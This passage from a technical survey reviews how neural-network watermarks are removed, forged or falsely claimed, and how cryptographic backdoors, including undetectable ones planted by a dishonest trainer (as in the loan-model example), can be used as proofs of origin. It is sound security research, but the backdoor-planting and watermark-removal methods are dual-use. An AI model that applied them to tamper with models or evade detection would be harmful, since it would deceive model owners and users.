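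None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, a thief could remove any of the marks while losing less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, the loss was at most two points for ten of the schemes and three for the other. Regularisation, distillation, distillation into a different architecture, and transfer learning each removed the 2018 mark on both datasets. In transfer learning, the thief takes a network already trained on other images and fine-tunes it on the stolen model's outputs. No single attack removed all eleven marks on ImageNet, but a combination of two did so on both datasets.

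Lukas and colleagues added the 2018 mark by fine-tuning an already trained network, which is the weaker of the two methods. This method may have made the mark easier to remove by altering the weights. It probably doesn't explain why distillation worked, because distillation also removed the mark of Shafieinejad and colleagues, who included the triggers in the original training.

The study rejects the assumption that a thief has little computing power. Training an ImageNet network from scratch took about 100 hours on one rented processor and cost $43, while removing the watermark by transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. Neither sum would deter a thief. If a model cost millions to train, removal at 23% of the training cost might deter one, but these experiments don't show whether the ratio stays the same at that size.

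Data was a more serious obstacle. A successful attack on ImageNet needed at least 500,000 images from the right domain, though they could be unlabelled. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning needed about 5,000. When the thief trained a new network using only images from a different domain, nearly all the CIFAR-10 marks survived, and the ImageNet copies were too inaccurate to be useful.

### Certified watermarks

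A watermark that survives known attacks may still be removed by a new one. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for a guarantee that covers every attack that changes the weights by less than a certain amount. They measure the change by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. In a network with ten million weights, changing each one by 0.0003 gives a length of about 0.95.

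The guarantee concerns a smoothed trigger score. To compute it, the verifier makes many copies of the suspect model, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all the weights of each copy, and counts how many triggers each noisy copy matches. The score is the median of these counts. Computing it requires the weights, so the guarantee applies only to white-box verification.

Let h_p(θ) be the trigger accuracy that a fraction p of the noisy copies of a model with weights θ fall below. The median is then h_{1/2}. For every change δ shorter than r,

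h_{1/2}(θ + δ) ≥ h_{Φ(−r/σ)}(θ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With r = σ = 1, Φ(−1) is about 0.16. So if 84% of the noisy copies of the marked model match at least half the triggers, the median is still at least half after any change shorter than 1. The reason is that a small change to θ only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one.

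To make the mark robust to noise, the owner also adds noise to the weights while training on the triggers. This doubled the computation and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3% to 86.0%. With unrelated images as triggers, the certified score on CIFAR-10 was 100% up to a radius of 0.6, 97% at 0.8, 35% at 1 and zero at 1.2. More noise extends the radius but lowers accuracy further.

A certificate of this type can't extend much further, because it has to cover every possible change to the weights within the radius, including harmful ones. Bansal and colleagues found a change of length 1.8 that reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 8.4%, no better than guessing. But a thief can move the weights much further in other directions without harming the model. Even at a low learning rate, fine-tuning for one pass through the data moved the weights by 2.85. They would leave a radius of 1 after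 about a third of the pass, and much sooner at a higher learning rate.

Beyond the certified radius, the results were mixed. After 50 passes of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the smoothed score was still 100%, but the network itself matched only about 10% of the triggers, so an owner who could only query the network would not have found the watermark. Distillation with regularisation, starting from the stolen weights, reduced the smoothed score to zero.

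Some recent schemes have been tested against weaker attacks than those of 2019 to 2021, which defeated marks that had survived ordinary fine-tuning. *Authority Backdoor* (2025) locks a model so that it works properly only when an authorised user adds a trigger. It reports that accuracy for authorised users barely changed, from 89.33% to 89.31%, after fine-tuning on 100 clean examples, whereas Liu and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 thief at least 5,000. *X-Mark* (2026) marks a medical image dataset so that models trained on it reveal their origin. The mark survived fine-tuning on 10% of the clean data for up to 100 passes, but the simulated thief updated only the fully connected layers and left the convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, unchanged. Neither test shows what would happen under the stronger earlier attacks.

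### Marks that survive distillation

Distillation is difficult to resist because a model's answers on ordinary inputs may contain no information about the watermark; computing power has little to do with it. Suppose a marked model and an unmarked one give exactly the same answers on all ordinary inputs. A thief who trains a new network on those answers gets the same result from either model, so the copy can't contain the trigger labels. The better a watermark preserves the model's ordinary behaviour, the less of it distillation can pass on. To survive distillation, a watermark has to be connected to how the model treats ordinary inputs.

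In *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024) achieve this without training the model on any triggers. They blend two photographs from different classes and keep the blend if the model assigns it to a third class. They then make altered copies of the model, typically 64, by adding random noise to its weights, and accept the blend as a trigger only if every copy gives it the same label. The triggers are therefore images that the model already misclassifies and that models with similar weights misclassify in the same way.

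The team used three kinds of distillation to copy CIFAR-10 networks and compared its own triggers with the certified watermarks of Bansal and colleagues. The table gives the average share of triggers that the copies matched.

| What the thief learned from | Certified marks | Triggers chosen by Pautov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model's probabilities for all classes | 7.67% | 85.1% |
| Only the model's chosen label | 6.33% | 73.7% |
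| Probabilities and true labels | 3% | 78% |

The new triggers also survived a change of architecture, with copies matching 80.1% of them.

But models that were not copied make many of the same mistakes. Pautov and colleagues tested networks of five other types, trained independently on CIFAR-10, and these matched between 53% and 58% of the triggers on average. Under the 40% threshold in the MPAI specification, all of these averages would count as evidence of copying. An owner would need a threshold between 58% and 74%, and would have to justify it with tests on independent models, since the simple calculation for random labels no longer applies. Networks trained on a dataset of house numbers matched only 13% to 14% of the triggers.

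The word "probabilistically" in the title refers to a lower bound of about 90% on the expected trigger accuracy of a randomly altered copy. With 100 triggers and the paper's settings, however, the proof guarantees this bound only with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The guarantee also covers only models within a distance of 40 from the original weights, and the distilled CIFAR-10 copies with the same architecture were 45 to 55 away on average. The evidence that these triggers survive distillation is therefore experimental, and a thief who knows how the owner chose them may find an attack that the experiments did not test.

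## Whether someone else can claim the model

A thief who can't remove a watermark may still be able to dispute it with a rival claim. The watermark test can also harm an honest developer if a dishonest accuser can make the developer's model pass it. Adi and colleagues distinguish three threats. Their theorem covers two, through the properties of non-trivial ownership and unforgeability, but not the third, ownership piracy, in which a thief trains a second mark into a model that already has one.

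In the non-trivial ownership game, the claimant first produces a marking key and a verification key. The challenger then trains and marks a new model, and the claimant wins if Verify accepts the claimant's keys for that model. In the unforgeability game, the claimant sees the marked model and the owner's verification key vk, and wins by producing a model and a marking key that Verify accepts with vk.

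Neither game covers a claimant who studies a finished model and then publishes a new key of their own. *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls this an ambiguity attack, which differs from piracy because the claimant leaves the model unchanged. *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019) describes forging trigger sets for networks that already had a watermark. The forgery took about 100 seconds of computing, and the networks matched the forged sets in full. In a test in *MeMark*, a claimant who could tune only the trigger recovered 18 of 32 bits, while one who could also choose which bits to claim after inspecting the model recovered all 32. Such a key can be recognized by its date, which is later than the model's.

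### Opening the owner's commitments

Adi and colleagues prove unforgeability by showing that a successful forger could be used to break the commitment scheme. Their proof uses an algorithm that receives a commitment c from someone else. The algorithm generates a key and a marked model in the usual way, replaces the first commitment in vk with c, and runs the forger. Because the commitments are hiding, the forger can't detect that c is unrelated to the model's triggers.

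Verify opens every commitment, so a forger who passes must be able to open c. But c is compatible with almost any content, and the forger cannot tell which content the sender chose, so the forger's opening almost certainly differs from the sender's. Together they would give two different openings of c, which the binding property prevents any efficient algorithm from finding.

This protection lasts only while the marking key is secret. The 2018 commitments contain triggers and labels but not the owner's name, so anyone who learns the marking key in one dispute could open the same commitments in a later one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* by including the claimant's identity in the commitment.

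### Preparing a key in advance

A claimant who has to commit before seeing the model can't change the key afterwards, because the commitment is binding. Their claim might still succeed by chance if some of their triggers coincide with the owner's, since the marked model is designed to give wrong answers on those. This is why a strong backdoor needs trigger sets that almost never overlap.

The formal condition concerns two sets that SampleBackdoor draws at random, but it still gives enough protection against a claimant who can pick any images. If an image appears in a random trigger set with probability p, it appears in both of two independent sets with probability p², so p² can't exceed the probability that the sets overlap. If that probability is at most 2^(−80), each image has a probability of at most 2^(−40) of being one of the owner's triggers, and a claimant with 100 images has at most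 about a one in 11 billion chance of hitting at least one trigger.

An owner can't meet this condition by picking images from an ordinary collection. Two people who each choose 100 images at random from the same million have about a 1% chance of sharing at least one. The collection would need around 10^28 images to reduce that chance to 2^(−80), so in practice the owner has to generate the triggers with a random process.

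After dealing with overlaps, Adi and colleagues estimate how often the model's output should differ from the claimant's trigger labels. Suppose n₁ of the claimant's triggers have a true label and n₂ do not. The claimant gives the first group wrong labels, and the model is wrong on at most a fraction ε of meaningful inputs, so they expect at least (1 − ε)n₁ mismatches in that group. If models label meaningless inputs at random, they expect (1 − 1/|L|)n₂ mismatches in the second group. Verify allows only ε(n₁ + n₂) mismatches, which is fewer than expected whenever ε is below one half. With 100 triggers, ten classes and ε = 0.1, they would expect about 90 mismatches, while Verify allows 10.

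### How many triggers an owner needs

A security proof has to show that the claimant's chance of winning is negligible, and the expected number of misses is not enough to show that. For a model with two classes, 100 abstract images and ε = 0.49, the claimant averages 50 misses and Verify allows 49. The inequality in the proof holds, but the claimant still wins 46% of the time.

The number of triggers has to be large enough to make such luck very unlikely. Suppose that an unrelated model matches each label with probability 1/|L|, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, then gives

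Pr[at least (1 − ε)|T| matches] ≤ exp(−2|T|(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²).

This is at most 2^(−n) if

|T| ≥ n ln 2 / (2(1 − ε − 1/|L|)²).

For n = 80 and ε = 0.1, the bound gives 44 triggers for ten classes and 174 for two. The bound is loose, and an exact binomial calculation shows that 31 are enough for ten classes. The 100 triggers in the 2018 experiments are therefore more than enough for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They would be too few for two classes, because an unrelated model would match at least 90 of the 100 labels with a probability of about 1.5 × 10^(−17), well above 2^(−80).

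Adi and colleagues print a different bound, in both the conference paper and the preprint:

|T| > n ln 2 / (1/|L| + ε − 1).

With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the denominator is −0.8, so the minimum number of triggers is negative and any number satisfies the formula. Reversing the sign would not fully fix it, because Hoeffding's inequality also squares the gap between the required match rate and the rate expected by chance.

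A lower threshold makes a mark harder to remove but requires more triggers. At the 40% threshold in the MPAI specification, the Hoeffding bound for ten classes rises from 44 triggers to 309. With two classes, no number of triggers would work at that threshold, because an unrelated model matches about half the labels.

### Chosen inputs and shared mistakes

The proof has a more serious weakness in how it treats meaningful inputs. A limit on a model's average error does little to limit its error on inputs that a claimant chooses, and the claimant needs only about 100 of the model's many mistakes.

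Reading ε-accuracy as a limit for every single input gives only limited protection. A newly trained model then makes the chosen mistake on each of the claimant's triggers with probability at most ε, but these mistakes may occur together. If one training run in ten produces a model that makes all of them, the condition holds with ε = 0.1 and the claimant succeeds a tenth of the time.

The claimant has never seen the target model, but can train similar ones and look for mistakes that they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found shared mistakes by comparing pairs of language models on questions that both got wrong. On one of its datasets, a pair would give the same wrong answer 12.7% of the time by chance, and every pair did so more often. More accurate models agreed more, so the problem may grow as models improve. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture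 also tended to agree more, which explains some of the agreement.

Meaningless inputs are no safer, because a claimant can often guess which class networks usually assign to noise. In *ChainMarks*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fed ten million random inputs to a CIFAR-10 network, which assigned up to 99.6% of them to one class and none to five of the ten classes. A CIFAR-100 network assigned no random inputs to 49 of its 100 classes.

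### False claims against honest developers

Liu, Zhang and colleagues exploited these weaknesses in an attack that succeeds even when the judge requires dated commitments. The dishonest accuser trains a model on the same kind of data as the future victim, then uses it to make adversarial examples by slightly altering ordinary images, rather than drawing random triggers. Such examples often transfer, meaning that they also fool models that weren't used to make them. The accuser commits to the altered images and their wrong labels, obtains a time-stamp and waits for someone else to release a model.

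Such a key can pass every check in Verify even if the accused model's developer copied nothing. The label "dog" on an altered photograph of a cat counts as wrong because a person still sees a cat. The commitments open correctly and are older than the accused model, and the model gives the committed labels.

The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, on ten classes from ImageNet, and on Amazon's Rekognition service, which detects features of faces. They considered several ways for a judge to set the threshold. The strictest is the lowest match rate among genuine copies of a marked model, and a middle option averages the match rates of copies and independent models. These are the results for the 2018 scheme, with 100 triggers:

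| Accused model | Middle threshold | Strictest threshold | Triggers matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks | 29% | 48% | 94.3% to 99% |
| ImageNet networks (ten classes) | 23.5% | 32% | 72.6% to 93.7% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 42.4% | 59% | 68.4% |

The ranges cover cases where the accused model had a different architecture, different training data, or both. Under Verify's own rule with ε = 0.1, which requires a match on 90% of the triggers, the claims would have succeeded against all the CIFAR-10 networks and the ImageNet network that had the accuser's architecture, but failed against Amazon. A strict threshold therefore gives honest developers some protection, but it also misses more stolen models, since the genuine copies that defined the strictest CIFAR-10 threshold matched as few as 48% of their triggers.

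The team also attacked five other schemes, and at the middle threshold the false claims succeeded against all six schemes on every dataset. At that threshold, an accuser whose CIFAR-10 model had 75% accuracy could claim a model with 86.3% accuracy. The accuser did need data from the same distribution as the victim's, so a model trained on rare or private data may be harder to claim.

Fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its existing behaviour without adding a mark, has a similar problem. Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *FIT-Print* that someone can falsely claim ownership of a model by using unusually easy inputs, on which any good model gives the same confident answer. For one method and a dataset of dog photographs, these inputs reduced the measured distance between independent models from 0.131 to 0.093, below the average of 0.108 for genuine copies. They propose optimising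 the inputs so that the owner's model produces a signature fixed in advance, then comparing the suspect model's output with that signature. In their tests, this stopped every false claim.

### Remedies and their costs

A judge can test a key on several independently trained models and reject it if they also produce the key's labels. This test rarely rejects an honest owner's key, because independent models are unlikely to reproduce randomly chosen labels. But an accuser who can query the judge's models may learn to make triggers that fool other models but not the judge's. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest limiting the number of claims or making them expensive.

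The judge could instead choose the triggers. In *GENIE* (2024), a watermark for networks that predict links in a graph, the owner obtains the trigger set from the judge, who records its hash on a dated public register. If the judge also draws the labels at random, this way of generating the key ensures the independence that the trigger-set calculation assumes. However, owners have to contact the judge about every model they release, even though few will ever have a dispute, and the judge learns all of their triggers.

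Developers can also protect themselves with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of matched triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, still above the middle threshold of 29%. It also reduced ordinary accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%, and it makes training take 3 to 30 times as long.

### Adding a second mark

In cases of ownership piracy, Adi and colleagues want the original mark to survive and, ideally, the pirate's mark to be easy to recognise or remove. They left this out of the theorem because a removable mark contradicts unremovability, but they tested it experimentally on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks that had learned their marks during the original training.

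The team trained each network on a second set of 100 trigger images, for as many passes as the first set had received, and then fine-tuned the network. The original mark survived and accuracy on its triggers improved, while accuracy on the new triggers dropped significantly. This suggested that a judge could identify the older mark by fine-tuning the disputed model and seeing which mark survived.

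A year later, Li, Wenger and colleagues got the opposite result in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They added pirate marks to networks for digits, faces, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, using 5,000 of the original training images. The networks matched 93% to 98% of the pirate's triggers and lost at most three points of ordinary accuracy. The original mark stayed at 98% in two networks but fell to about 50% in the other two. When they repeated the 2018 procedure with its fine-tuning step, the pirate mark did better than the original on all four tasks. Excluding the face network, the networks matched an average of 82% of the pirate's triggers and 57% of the original ones.

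The two teams used different networks, which may explain the disagreement. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was about 85% accurate, compared with almost 94% in the 2018 experiments. Either way, a judge can't rely on fine-tuning to show which mark came first.

Li and colleagues argue that piracy is possible because ordinary watermarks are largely independent of how a network classifies normal inputs, so someone else can add another. Their alternative makes normal accuracy depend on the owner's watermark from the start of training. Adding a new watermark then ruins the network, and repairing it took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch.

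### What a time-stamp settles

A time-stamped commitment proves that a key existed by a certain date and has not changed since. This defeats an ambiguity attack or a pirate if the owner published the commitment before releasing the model. *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) recommends an authorised time-stamp for resolving competing ownership claims, and *DAWN* (2019), which marks the answers of an online model, explicitly rules that the earliest commitment wins. Li and colleagues point out that a pirate who registers before the true owner wins under that rule.

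The date of a commitment does not show who trained the model, or that anyone trained the key into it. A false accuser who registers transferable triggers early will have an older commitment than any developer who registers later, so the rule in *DAWN* favours the accuser. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) proposes a more cautious procedure, in which an auditor declares the result inconclusive if more than one claim passes. This protects an honest developer who has a registered mark, but it may also let a pirate make the result inconclusive by marking a stolen copy and registering the new key before releasing the copy.

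A judge who tries to break the tie by testing both keys on both parties' registered models can't tell theft from a false accusation. If one party pirated the other's model, the owner's key should match both models, and the pirate's key should match only the pirate's copy. A successful false accusation produces the same pattern, because the accuser's transferable triggers match both models, while the victim's key matches only the victim's own. To distinguish the two cases, the judge still has to try the keys on independent models.

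For many models there may be no dates to compare. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and colleagues knew of no existing model with a time-stamp.

### Triggers from a cryptographic chain

*ChainMarks* prevents a claimant from freely choosing triggers. The owner picks a secret seed and applies a hash function to it repeatedly, and each output becomes one noise-like trigger image. Each trigger's label is one digit of the owner's digital signature, such as a hash of their name. *SSL-WM* (2022) had already suggested deriving a trigger from a hash of the owner's identity and a secret key.

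In a dispute, the owner reveals the seed and the judge regenerates the whole chain. A claimant can't adjust an image to suit a model, because the altered image would no longer be the hash of the image before it. The chain also helps with repeated disputes, because the owner can reveal only the last 20 images the hash function produced, and nobody can work backwards from those to the earlier ones.

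Choi and colleagues report that their scheme withstood an ambiguity attack that defeated the four others they tested, including the 2018 one, but their threshold for CIFAR-10 is much too low. They accept 14 matches out of 100 and, by fixing the expected number of matches at ten, calculate that a guesser would reach this with a probability below 10^(−7). But if a network assigns nearly all noise inputs to one class, the number of matches is roughly the number of times that class appears in the claimant's signature. In a random signature of 100 digits, a given class appears at least 14 times with a probability of about one in eight. Keeping the probability below 10^(−7) would require 29 matches, and keeping it below 2^(−80) would require 51.

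A higher threshold may still work, since CIFAR-10 networks kept 67% of the chained triggers on average after the study's attacks. Networks marked with the 2018 scheme kept 69%, so the chain, which protects against forged keys, doesn't make the mark harder to remove. Transfer learning defeated both schemes.

The owner of a chain also needs a dated commitment to the seed and signature. Without one, a claimant could wait for a model to appear and then search for a seed that fits it. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) gives this reason for registering the seed of its language-model fingerprint. The chain also doesn't stop piracy, because a thief can pick a new seed, generate a valid chain with their own signature, and train the stolen model on it.

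## Undetectable backdoors as proofs of origin

The watermarks described so far rely on a fixed list of triggers, and other people can copy or erase any trigger the owner reveals. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir replace the list with a secret key that can turn any input into a trigger. They studied these backdoors as a threat from dishonest trainers, but other researchers have since used them to prove where a model came from.

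### A key instead of a list

In one example, a bank pays a company to train a model that decides loan applications. The company secretly keeps a way to get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It can then sell this service to applicants.

The formal definition covers models with two labels, +1 and −1, and consists of two efficient algorithms:

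- Backdoor trains on labelled examples and returns a model M̂ together with a backdoor key bk.
- Activate takes an input x and the key bk, and returns an input x′ within a fixed distance of x such that M̂(x′) = −M̂(x).

The trigger set now contains everything that Activate can produce, rather than a fixed list T. This set may be far too large to list, but the key serves as a short description of it. The definition doesn't use the ground-truth function f. The model's answer on x′ is the opposite of its answer on x, so the answer on x′ is wrong only if the model was right about x.

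The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible advantage in telling whether a model came from Backdoor or from an honest training algorithm. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish three versions according to what the tester can see. In the weakest, the tester sees only averages such as the error rate, which a buyer measures in an accuracy test. For black-box undetectability, the tester can query the model, and for white-box undetectability, the tester has its full description. All three versions compare two ways of producing models, so they avoid a problem with the 2018 inequalities, which practically every accurate model satisfies for some choice of triggers.

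An owner who shows triggers to a judge also needs to know that nobody can use them to make new ones. Goldwasser and colleagues call this property non-replicability. They define it by comparing two adversaries who each try to find two nearby inputs that the model labels differently. Both have the model, but one can also request triggers made from inputs of their choice and may not reuse any trigger they receive. The backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggers gives that adversary at most a negligible advantage.

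The definition has to be comparative because models have adversarial examples even without a backdoor. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues explain why these are hard to avoid. If the inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits and a model is wrong on 1% of them, the inequality they use implies that about 99% of all strings are within 300 bit flips of one the model gets wrong. A keyed backdoor can work on every input, and as inputs get longer, the number of changes it requires falls far below this bound.

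### Backdoors from digital signatures

A digital signature scheme has a secret signing key and a public verification key. Whoever holds the signing key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature. Without the signing key, no efficient algorithm can sign a new message, even given signatures on many other messages.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if unforgeable digital signature schemes exist, every training procedure has a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. The backdoored model gives the same answers as the original except on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, so no feasible number of queries will reveal the backdoor. The backdoor is non-replicable because each trigger an adversary sees is a signed message, and seeing signed messages does not enable the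 adversary to forge new ones.

The theorem requires only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, because cryptographers can build digital signatures from any of them. It doesn't provide white-box undetectability, because someone with the full model can see that part of it checks signatures, though they still can't find an input that triggers the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make a backdoor survive further training. They convert any network into one that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method, whatever the new training objective. The conversion adds enough redundancy that changing any single weight slightly has no effect on the output. This guarantee is much narrower than Adi and colleagues' persistency, which covers every efficient way of removing a backdoor. A thief could still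 delete the signature check or train a new network on the model's outputs. A network that training can't change would also look suspicious.

### A signature-based watermark

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, turn the signature construction into a watermark. They attach a signature checker to an ordinary image classifier. The owner picks trigger images, assigns each a wrong label, signs them and gives everything to an auditor. When the auditor submits a trigger with its signature, the checker overrides the classifier and returns the assigned label.

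The team tested this on ResNet-18 networks, using 100 images of handwritten digits as triggers:

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Triggers matched without valid signatures | Triggers matched with valid signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% | 14% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% | 0% | 100% |

The watermark does not reduce accuracy because the classifier never trains on the triggers. The 14% is consistent with random guessing among ten classes. The perfect scores show that the checker works as programmed, whereas in the 2018 experiments the network had to learn the labels.

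The method can also trace leaks. In a simulation, each of 100 users received a copy of the model with its own set of trigger labels. Every copy matched all of its own labels, but on CIFAR-10 it matched only 10.04% of another user's labels on average. The highest match between a copy and the wrong user was 23%. With 9,900 pairs of copies and wrong users, chance alone would produce about one match that high, so a threshold well above 23% would reliably identify the leaked copy.

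Ngo and colleagues call the watermark persistent because no change to the classifier affects the checker, but their proof assumes that the thief leaves the checker in place. Their threat model allows for a thief who obtained the model through malware or an insider, and a thief with the complete model could remove the checker and keep the classifier. Ngo and colleagues acknowledge that their methods strictly require the adversary to have only black-box access.

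A thief can distill the model with only black-box access, and the watermark doesn't survive this either, because the thief never submits a valid signature. Ngo and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to authenticate. These measures make copying harder but don't help identify existing copies.

The auditor also needs a way to submit the signatures, but a thief's website may accept only images. In a separate attack experiment, the team hid signatures inside images. A signature from Dilithium2, the quantum-resistant scheme they used for the watermark, is 2,420 bytes long and didn't fit in a CIFAR-10 image. It fit in an ImageNet image, but extracting it took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image.

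### Hiding a backdoor from someone with the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues prove white-box undetectability only for networks with a single hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed while training adjusts the output layer. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution that contains a secret direction. Detecting this direction would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. For one type of network, that problem is Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which is based on lattices. For another, it is sparse principal component analysis, whose presumed hardness rests on the difficulty of finding hidden groups in random graphs.

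The restriction to random layers makes a proof possible. Proving that two kinds of model are indistinguishable requires knowing the distribution of the honest model's weights. That distribution is known when the trainer draws the weights at random and never updates them, but nobody has a comparable description of the weights that a deep network learns.

A cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data doesn't rule out this backdoor. The proof would also have to cover how the trainer chose the random numbers, or the client would have to supply them.

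The construction has a serious drawback as proof of ownership because Activate adds the same key to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two and recover the key. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training procedure can have a backdoor that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The CLWE construction has a further problem. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. In their terms, the backdoor has a strength below one. The definition of undetectability doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only whether others can notice the backdoor, whereas a proof of origin requires a key that lets the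 owner do something nobody else can.

Researchers have extended white-box backdoors to other networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for making programs unintelligible. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, these constructions are far from practical, and even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. Other work from 2026 targets ordinary image classifiers but offers computational or experimental evidence of undetectability instead of a statistical guarantee.

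### From wrong answers to similar outputs

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that lets the key holder find collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. The earlier constructions instead let the key holder find nearby inputs with different outputs. In a system that recognises faces by comparing a network's outputs, for example, a collision might produce a false match.

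Their theorem applies to deep networks that satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n input numbers by a random matrix to produce a smaller number m. The matrix entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, and training doesn't change them.
2. The remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors.
3. The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

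A random first layer is a reasonable design because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs while reducing their number of dimensions. The second constraint ensures that any collision in the output comes from the first layer, where the cryptographic argument applies. The third constraint, which restricts inputs to small whole numbers, is essential because it makes it hard to find a change to the input that leaves the first layer's output the same. If inputs could be any real numbers, anyone with the weights could find such a change by solving a system of linear equations.

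The second constraint excludes most ordinary classifiers. A ten-class classifier, for example, usually reduces its internal numbers to ten outputs, which discards information and so can shrink some distances to zero. The theorem is better suited to networks that produce embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that should be similar for similar inputs.

Collisions exist in honest networks too. There are 2^n ways to raise or lower every pixel by one, but the first layer compresses the result to m numbers, so some changes have almost no effect on any of those numbers. Finding such a change is hard. A dishonest trainer knows one, z, because they choose it before drawing the first layer, so they can add z to any input x and get nearly the same output.

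### How close the two kinds of network are

The distributions of honest and backdoored networks differ by at most about √(m/n) in total variation distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. This limits the advantage of every test, even one with unlimited computing power, whereas the 2022 constructions are undetectable only to efficient tests.

However, √(m/n) isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues found a simple test with an advantage of about that size. The test sums the squares of all the first-layer weights. This sum averages mn in an honest network and slightly more than mn − m in a backdoored one. If n = 10,000 and m = 100, the averages are 1,000,000 and about 999,900, but the sum typically varies by about 1,400 between networks. A tester who sees a single network would guess correctly about 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a few thousand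 networks from the same trainer, the difference would become clear.

### Backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues define strength as the ratio δ₁/δ₀ of two distances between outputs. No efficient algorithm without the key can achieve a distance below δ₁. The denominator, δ₀, is the largest distance between the outputs on x and x + z, over all inputs x. A strength above one means that the key gives its holder an ability that others lack.

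Under their lattice assumption, the strength is at least about

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D),

where D measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, the formula gives about 10^27 before dividing by D. But D can grow quickly with depth. At a common setting, the activation function they use shrinks negative numbers by a factor of 100, so each layer can multiply D by 100. Even if the layers cause no other distortion, ten layers reduce the guaranteed strength to about 10^7, and at fourteen it falls below one. The actual strength may be much higher, because the bound assumes the worst distortion in every layer.

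The team also tested how hard collisions are to find in a single random layer with n = 100. With m = 10, 20 and 30, the planted change altered the layer's output by between 1.6 × 10^(−10) and 3.3 × 10^(−10). The best of three general search algorithms found changes that altered it by 0.03 to 0.13, hundreds of millions of times more. A fourth algorithm, which searches for short vectors in lattices, can recover the planted change if the trainer makes its effect on the output too small, but otherwise it failed in tests with n up to 50.

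They then trained an embedding network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier that used the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Accuracy fell to about 86.5% after they reduced the images' contrast to make room for the backdoor. Adding a scaled-up version of z to a picture of an ankle boot changed its embedding much less than replacing the picture with one of another ankle boot did.

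This network shows that the backdoor works, but it provides little evidence that the backdoor is undetectable. Its first layer reduces 784 numbers to 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57, far too large to be reassuring. The theorem also doesn't cover the backdoors in the single-layer tests, which are much stronger than its formula allows. Bogdanov and colleagues think that only inefficient tests may be able to detect such strong backdoors, but they haven't proved it.

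### A proof of ownership with two queries

A trainer who knows z can use it as evidence. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that there is a public verification algorithm V with these properties:

- The marked network is statistically close to an honestly trained one.
- V always accepts the trainer's proof.
- An efficient forger who has the full network, including all its weights, can produce a proof that V accepts only with negligible probability.

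The proof is z. V runs the network on an input of all zeros and on z, then accepts if the two outputs are close enough. For a Fashion-MNIST picture, z consists of 784 plus or minus signs, which fit in 98 bytes. V needs only black-box access, though the service must return the embedding, not just a label.

Forgery has negligible probability even though the marked and honest networks are only moderately close. The proof uses a second measure of closeness, Rényi divergence, to show that a forger who succeeds on marked networks with probability p would succeed on honest ones with probability at least roughly p². If p were not negligible, p² wouldn't be either, and the forger could find collisions in honest networks, which the lattice assumption rules out.

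This scheme protects against forgery better than the 2018 scheme, which needs dated commitments to stop a stranger from claiming a model by collecting its mistakes. Studying the finished network doesn't help a stranger claim it. Preparing a key in advance doesn't help either, because a change chosen beforehand will almost certainly affect the output of a new random first layer. The scheme also doesn't need a person to check whether labels are wrong.

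But the proof shows only where the first layer came from, and someone else may have trained the rest. If a developer downloads a supposedly random first layer and builds a network on it, the supplier may know a collision and be able to claim the network. Developers can prevent this by drawing their own random numbers.

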